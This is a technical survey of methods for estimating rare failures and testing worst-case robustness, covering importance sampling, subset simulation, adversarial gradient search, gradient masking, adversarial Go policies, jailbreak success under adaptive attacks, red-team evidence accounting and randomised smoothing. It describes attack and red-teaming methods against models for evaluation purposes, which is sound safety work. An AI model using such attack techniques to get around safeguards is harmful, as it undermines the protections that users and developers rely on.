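Suppose this takes six levels with a share of 0.1 at each. The estimate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. Each share has a relative error of about 9.5%, so the estimate has a relative error of about 23% if the levels are independent. Direct sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy. The real advantage is smaller, because prompts made by modifying other prompts are not independent. Still, estimating a failure ten times rarer adds only about 900 runs with this method, whereas direct sampling needs ten times as many runs.

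Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. Their lowest estimate was about 2 in 10,000, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and took 3,700 runs. In four cases they compared five repeated estimates with direct sampling, and the averages agreed within the margin of error. They do not claim accuracy for much smaller probabilities, such as the one in the six-level example. They also warn that ties, such as several responses of the same length, can bias the result.

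### When nothing leads towards the failure

These methods save runs only if the tester can tell a near miss from an ordinary pass. Suppose a tester of the ten-switch system sees only pass or fail and does not know which position of each switch is "on". Every passing setting then has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so there is no line to extrapolate. The tester also can't tell which settings importance sampling should favor. In subset simulation, all the passing settings tie, so there is no most severe 10% to keep. The tester therefore needs something like 1/p tests, as in direct sampling.

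Language models often provide a graded score, such as the length of an answer or the probability of a harmful sentence that the model did not choose. For other failures, such as an AI agent deleting important data, the outcome may be only yes or no. Yang and colleagues therefore separate the definition of the failure from the signal that guides the search. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command. A signal that is too broad wastes samples on harmless cases, but one that is too narrow is more dangerous because it can leave some routes to the failure unexplored.

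Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, is a form of importance sampling that retrains the model's own weights to raise the signal. A penalty keeps the retrained model close to the original, and the method adjusts this penalty during training according to how uneven the importance weights are. They tested it mainly on whether a particular rare token appears in a short text. They chose this event because they could check the estimate against an accurate reference value, which they got by adding up the model's probabilities for the token at each position. This works even when the token never appears.

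For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training it required. In tests on GPT-2 Small with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. The guiding signal in these tests was the log-probability of the token itself, which is close to ideal. A developer looking for a complicated failure in an agent would have to use a worse signal.

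Even with a good score to guide it, sampling may miss very rare failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts sampling methods from statistical physics, using a score to guide repeated changes to a text. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to its reliance on small local changes, which have difficulty reaching isolated groups of failing texts.

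### Scoring the estimates

To compare estimators, we have to decide which errors are worse. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. An estimate of zero then has a squared error 81 times smaller than an estimate of one in 100,000, although zero is the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. Measures based on ratios or logarithms have the opposite problem, because they are infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero.

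Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p̂, it is

∫ (t − q) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the two penalties are about equal. At α = 2, with ε close to zero, an estimate ten times too low has a loss nearly five times as large as one ten times too high.

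One study compared methods for estimating how often random inputs make small language models predict a particular token, using tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Two other methods worked on activations. When underestimates and overestimates counted equally, the study's own staged method was more accurate than the older one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. The older method did better when underestimates counted more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method, though it would produce more false alarms.

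The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times among them, so the ranking is least certain for the rarest events.

### Each probability belongs to a distribution

A very precise estimate can still concern inputs that nobody uses. RARETRAP builds its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a chosen language model. The results can depend heavily on that choice. These are the estimated probabilities of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

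| Tested model | Prompts built with its own vocabulary | Prompts built with Qwen3 0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Nemotron runs on far more often than Mistral when each model gets prompts drawn from its own vocabulary, but about a tenth as often when both get the same prompts. Only the shared prompts allow a direct comparison, and even they don't show how often the models would run on for ordinary users. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence." The prompts are unusual, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them when the tested model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

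An estimate for a single natural query may also not hold when the query is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rewording.

They then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the queries they tested would have closely resembled some used for the forecast. Real users would make requests that are new in substance as well as wording.

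Aviation engineers have a better basis for their reference distributions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes statistical models of how aircraft behave near one another, fitted to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Engineers draw simulated encounters from these models, use importance sampling to make near collisions more common, and reweight the results. The models need updating as traffic changes, and engineers may have to rely on expert judgement instead of data for new kinds of aircraft.

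### Searching for the most probable failure

Engineers cannot learn how a system fails from its failure probability alone. A search can find examples of failures, but one that ignores probability may return failures that would never occur in practice. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend.

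The search chooses a sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, such as a pilot's turns and changes of speed. Among the sequences that end in a failure, it tries to find the one with the highest value of p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …, where p comes from a model of how aircraft normally fly. Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves its choices by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward has three parts:

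- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near collision
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first part favours likely sequences. If the bonus is large enough, the algorithm first finds a failure and then looks for a more probable one. The distance penalty is the graded score.

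The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, direct sampling found none. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to trouble and the search chose what happened next, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Other researchers ran a later prototype through about six million simulated encounters and found a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search had missed it.

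The examples were useful to the designers. In some, three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way, a known problem that the developers were working to fix. Other examples depended on a pilot suddenly swerving towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even less likely than their model implied, because it left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. An error in the assumed distribution can therefore distort a search for likely failures as well as an estimate.

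They also searched 2,700 starting positions for flight paths on which only one of two systems, ACAS X or its predecessor TCAS, had a near collision. They found 28 on which only ACAS X did and 39 on which only TCAS did. These counts depend on how well the search worked on each system, so by themselves they are weak evidence about relative safety. Large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS, provide stronger evidence.

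*ASTPrompter* (2024) applies the idea to language models, training one model to write prompts that are both likely as ordinary text and likely to draw unsafe text from another. The probability of a failure found this way also says something about the overall failure rate. If the inputs are finite in number and x* is the most probable failure, then

p(x*) ≤ failure probability ≤ (number of failing inputs) × p(x*)

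The lower limit holds for any verified failure. If a failing input has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the stated distribution, the system fails at least that often. The upper limit holds only if the search found the most probable failure and the tester knows how many inputs fail. For a language model, that number may be so large that the upper limit is useless.

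## Worst-case search: what success and failure each show

Adaptive stress testing prefers likely failures to unlikely ones. Worst-case search ignores likelihood and looks for the most harmful input in a stated set.

### Maximising the loss over an allowed set

Take an input x with the right answer y, and let C(x) be the set of changed inputs that the tester allows. With L again measuring the error, the search tries to find

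worst loss = max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in C(x)

For images, a common choice of C(x) lets each brightness value change by at most ε. A standard value of ε is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in most practical settings, so no known method solves every case quickly.

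The choice of C(x) is part of the safety claim. If C(x) includes every possible image, a tester can "fool" a classifier by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues therefore want developers to state C(x) in advance, and they count only failures inside it as refuting the claim. They concede that limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly. They think a model that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, but a model that passes may still fail under realistic conditions.

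### Climbing the gradient

The standard search for image classifiers is projected gradient ascent, which papers usually call projected gradient descent. It relies on the gradient of the loss, a list with one number for each brightness value in the image. Each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The search works as follows:

1. Start from the natural image or from a random point in C(x).
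2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Raise each brightness value by a small step α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original level, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the image with the highest loss.

In symbols, each round computes

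new image = clip(image + α × sign(gradient of L))

where "clip" stands for step 4. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used α = 0.15ε and 20 rounds for a version of this search. With ε = 8, each step is 1.2 levels and 20 steps cover 24 levels. That is enough to cross the allowed range of 16 levels from one end to the other and still have some steps left.

The search climbs whichever slope it starts on, which may not lead to the highest point. Suppose only one brightness value can change, by up to 8 levels either way. Say the margin, the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the right label, is lowest at a change of −4 and rises steadily on both sides, to −1 at +8 and to 2 at −8. A search that starts from the unchanged image climbs towards +8, stops at a margin of −1 and finds no failure, although the classifier fails at −8. A random start lands on the other slope with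 probability 1/4. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in practice. In this example, ten random starts would all miss the failing slope about 6% of the time.

### A lower bound on the worst loss

Every image that the search tries belongs to C(x), so the highest loss found is a lower bound on the worst loss in C(x), whatever method the tester used. If that loss is high enough to count as a failure, the image that produced it proves that a failure exists, and anyone can check it. If it is not, the worst loss could still be far higher, because the search alone proves nothing about the images it did not try. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that C(x) contains no failure.

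The same applies to robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which the search finds no failure. Because a search can miss failures, this figure is an upper limit on the true share. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two searches that change a limited number of pixels. Over 13 settings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the new search found failures in 455 cases where the existing one found none, and the reverse happened in 263 cases. Each setting used 1,000 or 2,000 images, so these counts are at most a few percent of the total. But in each of these cases, relying only on the search that missed the failure would have led to a false claim that none existed.

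Carlini and colleagues recommend combining searches image by image, counting an image as a failure if any search succeeds on it. Suppose two searches each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, with 10 images in common. Each search alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they fool the classifier on 50 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

### Gradients that mislead the search

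A defence can remove the slope, or gradient, that the search follows without removing any failures, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a classifier first rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to the image then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search never leaves its starting point. The tester has little more to go on than someone who tests the ten-switch system and sees only pass or fail. Random noise inside a classifier can have a similar effect, because the gradient then points in a different direction each time it is computed.

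A tester who knows about the defence can often recover a useful gradient. If the defence rounds the image, Carlini and colleagues suggest rounding as usual when computing the output, but computing the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. If the defence adds noise, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) traces how often weak tests have hidden such problems. In 2018, researchers identified misleading gradients as a systematic fault and broke seven defences from one leading conference. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as testing them, which is one reason to ask developers to publish their code. In 2020, another team re-tested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four searches. Robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

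The problem has persisted. The image models in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) kept an accuracy of about 80% to 90% under a standard gradient search but were still fully breakable. Their added component was smooth, so it had no rounding step, which is the usual warning sign. Talluri describes two more cases from 2025. TRADES, an established training method, masks gradients under certain settings. A group of defences that clean each image with a generative model also appeared robust, but that robustness collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

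Schwinn and colleagues observe that most defences of this kind eventually proved flawed, often under standard tests that already existed when developers published the defences. The early results were wrong mainly because developers tested too weakly, not because attackers later invented new methods.

### Checking the search itself

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can expose a faulty search. The main ones compare its results with what a working search should produce.

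| Check | Result to expect from a working search | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | About the same success rate | The search stopped too early |
| Enlarge the allowed set | More successes, eventually 100% | The search has an error |
| Search without using gradients | Fewer successes | The gradients are misleading |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | Fewer successes | The search is missing easy failures |
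| Reuse failing images from a similar model | Fewer successes | The gradients are misleading |
| Remove the defence and search again | Many successes | The search has an error |

The second check works because a large enough change makes the task impossible. If a tester can move every brightness value by half the full range, they can turn any image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. If the reported accuracy at that limit is higher than guessing would give, it must be a mistake.

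The first check matters because the number of steps needed varies widely. Searches with ε = 8 usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence took a million steps to attack. An attacker who can run 100 steps can almost always run 1,000, so a low step limit is rarely realistic.

Passing all these checks does not prove that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass. They put more weight on adaptive search, in which the tester studies the defence and designs a search to defeat it.

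Some of the checks also transfer poorly to language models. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that even unrestricted searches could not break these models without considerable manual effort, and that people still outperformed automated methods. So if a search with no limit on the prompt succeeds less than 100% of the time, that does not show the test is faulty, as it would for an image classifier. An automated search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for a classifier.

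### Where the image leaderboards stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 models for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, the newest of which dated from 2024. They averaged 53.4% accuracy under attack. The best model reached 75.3% and classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack fooled it on about one in five of the images it otherwise got right. Thirty models for ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, averaged 46.7% in tests where the attack was allowed half as much change.

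Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 is right 99.5% of the time, and the top defended model makes about 13 times as many errors. On average, the 98 defended models are 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier. The gap shrinks to 7.6 points when Bunzel compares them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, so part of it comes from differences in design.

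These rankings apply to only one kind of change. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the benchmark counted only the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is an extreme example of the gap between average and worst-case performance. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but could not see the network's weights.

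The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead, by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented the mistake and repeated the search, which found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges certain large groups of stones that form a ring, so the adversary can capture them.

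The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without look-ahead. It won 95.7% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of games against the original program when that program examined ten million positions per move.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness, which more than 15,000 GPU-days of training had not removed. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had little chance to learn to defend against an attack it never used. KataGo's victories over strong players were good evidence of its average skill, but they did little to show that no weak opponent could beat it.

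Go should favour defence, since players have limited legal moves and people easily learn to avoid the ring trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to train on positions from the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

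| Defended program | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
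| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The original adversary never beat the December 2023 program, so a tester who used only that adversary would have reported no failures. But further training against the defended program raised the adversary's win rate to 92%. This training took 8% of the computation used for the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variation on the old one.

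The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further did not help. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day make a Go program fully robust.

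For language models, attack success rates rise by widely varying amounts between fixed and adaptive tests. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rise from at most 0.2% to between 5% and 9% for two recent Anthropic models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from near zero to over 90% for most of 12 defences.

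### When a clean search is evidence

A clean search is evidence of safety if the same search would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, this idea takes the form of two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that the search succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

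(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. Here are two illustrative searches that are equally good at breaking unsafe models:

| q₁ | q₀ | Odds multiplied by | Evidence from one clean campaign | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 2/3 | 0.58 bits | 40% |

Five clean campaigns of the second kind together provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign of the first kind. If q₀ were also 0.9, a clean result would provide no evidence. A developer who reports only that a search breaks 90% of unsafe models therefore leaves out q₀, which readers also need to interpret a clean result.

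A good search can be much more efficient than a fixed benchmark. Kaur calculates that a benchmark testing whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to match 3.17 bits of evidence from a search.

The meaning of "acceptable" depends on the claim. For an absence claim, an acceptable model has no failures in the stated set, so q₀ is zero if the judge produces no false positives. A clean result then reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by 90% if q₁ is 0.9, but by only 10% if q₁ is 0.1.

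For other claims, an acceptable model may have some failures, such as ones that do little harm. A successful search then proves that a failure exists, but not that the model is unacceptable. In the second row of the table, a success multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06.

### Counting campaigns, not prompts

The formula treats one whole campaign as one trial. An expert who tries 100 prompts and bases each on the response to the last has run one trial, because the prompts are not independent. Counting them as 100 trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317. Kaur considers this miscounting the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first.

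Even separate campaigns may miss the same flaws. Suppose a search always finds nine of ten kinds of flaw and never finds the tenth, so its q₁ is 0.9 on average. The first clean campaign rules out the nine kinds, but repeating the search adds no information because it would miss the tenth kind every time. Running several searches that work differently is therefore more useful than repeating the best one.

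### Positive controls

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the flaw. They run the search on it repeatedly and record how often the search succeeds. The checks that remove a defence or attack a deliberately broken model follow the same principle. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them.

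A few successes do not establish a high q₁. If ten independent runs all succeed, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. Showing at the same confidence level that q₁ is at least 0.9 takes 29 successes in a row. With q₀ = 0.1, a clean campaign provides about 1.8 bits of evidence if q₁ is 0.74, compared with 3.17 if q₁ is 0.9. Testers also risk overestimating q₁ if they tune the search on the same control they use to measure it.

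A positive control must resemble the model under test. The original Go adversary won 97% of its games against the undefended KataGo, so it would have passed a positive control on that program. But it won no games against the defended program, which still had almost the same weakness. A defended program with a known flaw would have been a better control. A planted flaw can also be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that can detect tests may not show a flaw that the control does show.

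Estimating q₀ is harder because testers need a model they have good reason to consider acceptable. If they can show only that q₀ is below some limit, they can use that limit in the formula. Using the limit is cautious because a higher q₀ makes a clean result weaker evidence.

### Failures too improbable to matter

One objection to worst-case search is that it finds inputs that would almost never arise. Carlini and colleagues accept this in part. They write that if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, robustness may not justify any loss of ordinary accuracy. They also note that attackers may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars crash, a threat that researchers often cite.

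However, an adversary chooses its inputs. Suppose a system fails once in a billion ordinary uses, and one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time. Attackers then cause about 900 times as many failures as ordinary use does.

How much this matters depends on the share of inputs that come from attackers and how harmful each error is. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is wrong on 6.4% of ordinary images and at least 24.7% of attacked ones. The best ordinary classifier is wrong on 0.5% of ordinary images. If attackers always fool the ordinary classifier and all errors are equally harmful, the RobustBench model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of images come from attackers. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error, the threshold drops to about 1 in 1,300 images. Both thresholds are somewhat too low if AutoAttack missed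 some of the RobustBench model's failures.

The reply also requires that an attacker can supply the failing input. Wang and colleagues discuss another study that made KataGo play badly by adding two carefully chosen moves to the board. In the altered game record, KataGo appeared to have just chosen a poor move. Someone able to force such a move could simply make KataGo resign. Wang and colleagues' own adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and human experts have since used its strategy, without a computer's help, to beat Go programs.

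## What error under random noise implies about the nearest failure

For the ten-switch system, the failure rate does not indicate where the failure lies. An image, by contrast, is a list of numbers, so the distance between two images can be measured. If the noise in a random test also has a known distribution, the error rate under that noise is geometrically related to the distance to the nearest error. Distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared differences between brightness values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

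### Flat boundaries

The link between error under random noise and the nearest failure is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each brightness value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks a label according to whether the total exceeds a threshold. The boundary between the two labels is flat. If an image lies at distance D from the boundary, the smallest change that causes an error has length D and points straight at the boundary. A change in a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, and if the image has d brightness values, only about 1/√d of the change's length moves the image towards the boundary. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to cause an error, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers*. The small photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 brightness values, so the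 factor is about 55. For ImageNet photographs it is about 400.

The factor varies with direction. A random direction's component toward the boundary is roughly Z/√d, where Z is a standard normal variable, so the length needed to reach the boundary is D√d/|Z|. This length is more than 1.5D√d for half of all directions and more than 8D√d for one in ten.

An attacker with only a little freedom can cause a failure with a much smaller change than random noise needs. If the attacker can pick the best combination of m randomly chosen directions, out of d dimensions in total, the change must be about √(d/m) times the minimum length D. When m is 1% of d, that is only ten times the minimum. Fawzi and colleagues made a network label a photograph "pineapple" by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

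Neural networks have curved boundaries, but the same rule holds approximately if the curvature is small enough. In tests on four image networks, the average length needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The smallest m tested was 1% of the dimensions, and the curvature condition gets stricter as m falls, so the evidence is weaker for a single random direction.

### From an error rate to a distance

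Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry to predict distances. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal error with standard deviation σ to each brightness value. However many dimensions there are, the part of this noise that points at a flat boundary is also normal with standard deviation σ. A noisy image therefore crosses a boundary at distance D with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for D gives

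distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In their example, a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. Typical noise has length σ√d, which is 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, so the nearest error is about 1/24 as far from the clean image as a typical noisy image is. In three dimensions, typical noise would be only 0.17 long, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

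Lowering the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. At σ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Error rate under noise | Distance of the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

If random noise causes an error once in a billion trials, random testing would almost never find one, but a search could find one with a change about a ninth as long as the noise.

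To test whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy versions of each test image. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient ascent, the standard method. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, typical distances were close to the prediction. A network trained against a worst-case search deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Some of the true distances may be shorter, because a search can miss the nearest error.

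Individual images fit less well. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at 0.246 and the search found one at 0.189. A search that could aim for any wrong label found another at 0.024. For a CIFAR-10 image with a reported error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04, the formula gives 0.115, and the search found an error at 0.159. (The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%.)

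Error under random noise does not always predict how close the nearest failure is. One network for handwritten digits, trained against a worst-case search, resisted small changes to every pixel but classified only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The first network seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white before doing anything else.

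Despite such exceptions, testers can use noise to check a defence with little compute. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from the search, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### A bound for any classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Take an image x₀, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let E be the set of errors, which a noisy image hits with probability μ. If μ is below 1/2, then

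median distance from a noisy image to E ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

with equality when E is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If μ is 1/2 or more, the median distance is zero. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. A fuller version of the theorem shows that at least 99% of them lie within 0.47.

The theorem bounds distances from the noisy images, not from x₀. Suppose a classifier is right on every image within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong on every image beyond that. In 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy images lie beyond that distance, so the error rate is again 1%, but the nearest error to x₀ is 5.71 away, not 0.23. The theorem still holds because a typical noisy image is 5.54 from x₀ and therefore only 0.17 from an error.

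Finding no errors in a random noise test doesn't bound the distance from x₀ to the nearest error, because the random samples can miss a small region of errors right next to x₀.

The median distances for the five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the theorem's limit. Increasing them much further would require reducing errors under noise, which is difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

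### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the system so that good results under noise do rule out nearby errors. It starts from any classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which labels an image with whichever label f is most likely to give to noisy copies of it. In practice, g runs f on many copies and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the top label with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g gives the same label to every image within a distance of

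R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the half-space formula again, with p = 1 − μ. The proof bounds how far an attacker can lower the probability of the top label by moving the image a distance r. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p when noise is added to the original image, the probability falls most for one whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. For that classifier, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The top label therefore keeps a probability above 1/2 for every such classifier as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

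An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore has three different meanings, depending on the system:

| System | What the error rate implies |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | The nearest error is 0.23 from the image |
| Any classifier | At least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error |
| Smoothed classifier | Its label stays the same within 0.23 of the image |

Testers must estimate p from samples. If all n samples get the same label, the lower bound on p at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound in another form. With 100,000 unanimous samples and 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this confidence, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake, and a million samples raise the limit only to 4.35σ. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

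Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct, with a certificate at this radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small compared with the changes that other tests allow. Changing every brightness value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4 levels out of 255 gives a distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

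Each certificate is a claim that g does not fail on any image within R of one test image. It does not cover the original classifier f, which may fail on a neighbouring image or even on the unaltered one. A developer who certifies g but deploys f therefore has no certificate for the deployed system.

Deploying g requires many runs of f for every answer, and g has to abstain when the vote is too close. At one noise level, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 samples per photograph, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force more abstentions with changes slightly smaller than the certified radius.

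### Allowing a small share of failures

A developer may find the worst case too strict and the average too lenient. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition of robustness in between. Like the test in *PRoA*, it allows errors on at most a share ρ of the permitted changes to an image, but the paper also trains networks to meet it. Training replaces the maximum loss with the lowest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the changes. At ρ = 0, this level is the worst-case loss, except that it excludes failures with zero probability.

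They compared training methods on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels per brightness value:

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Correct under worst-case search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Against a worst-case search | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| For probabilistic robustness | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

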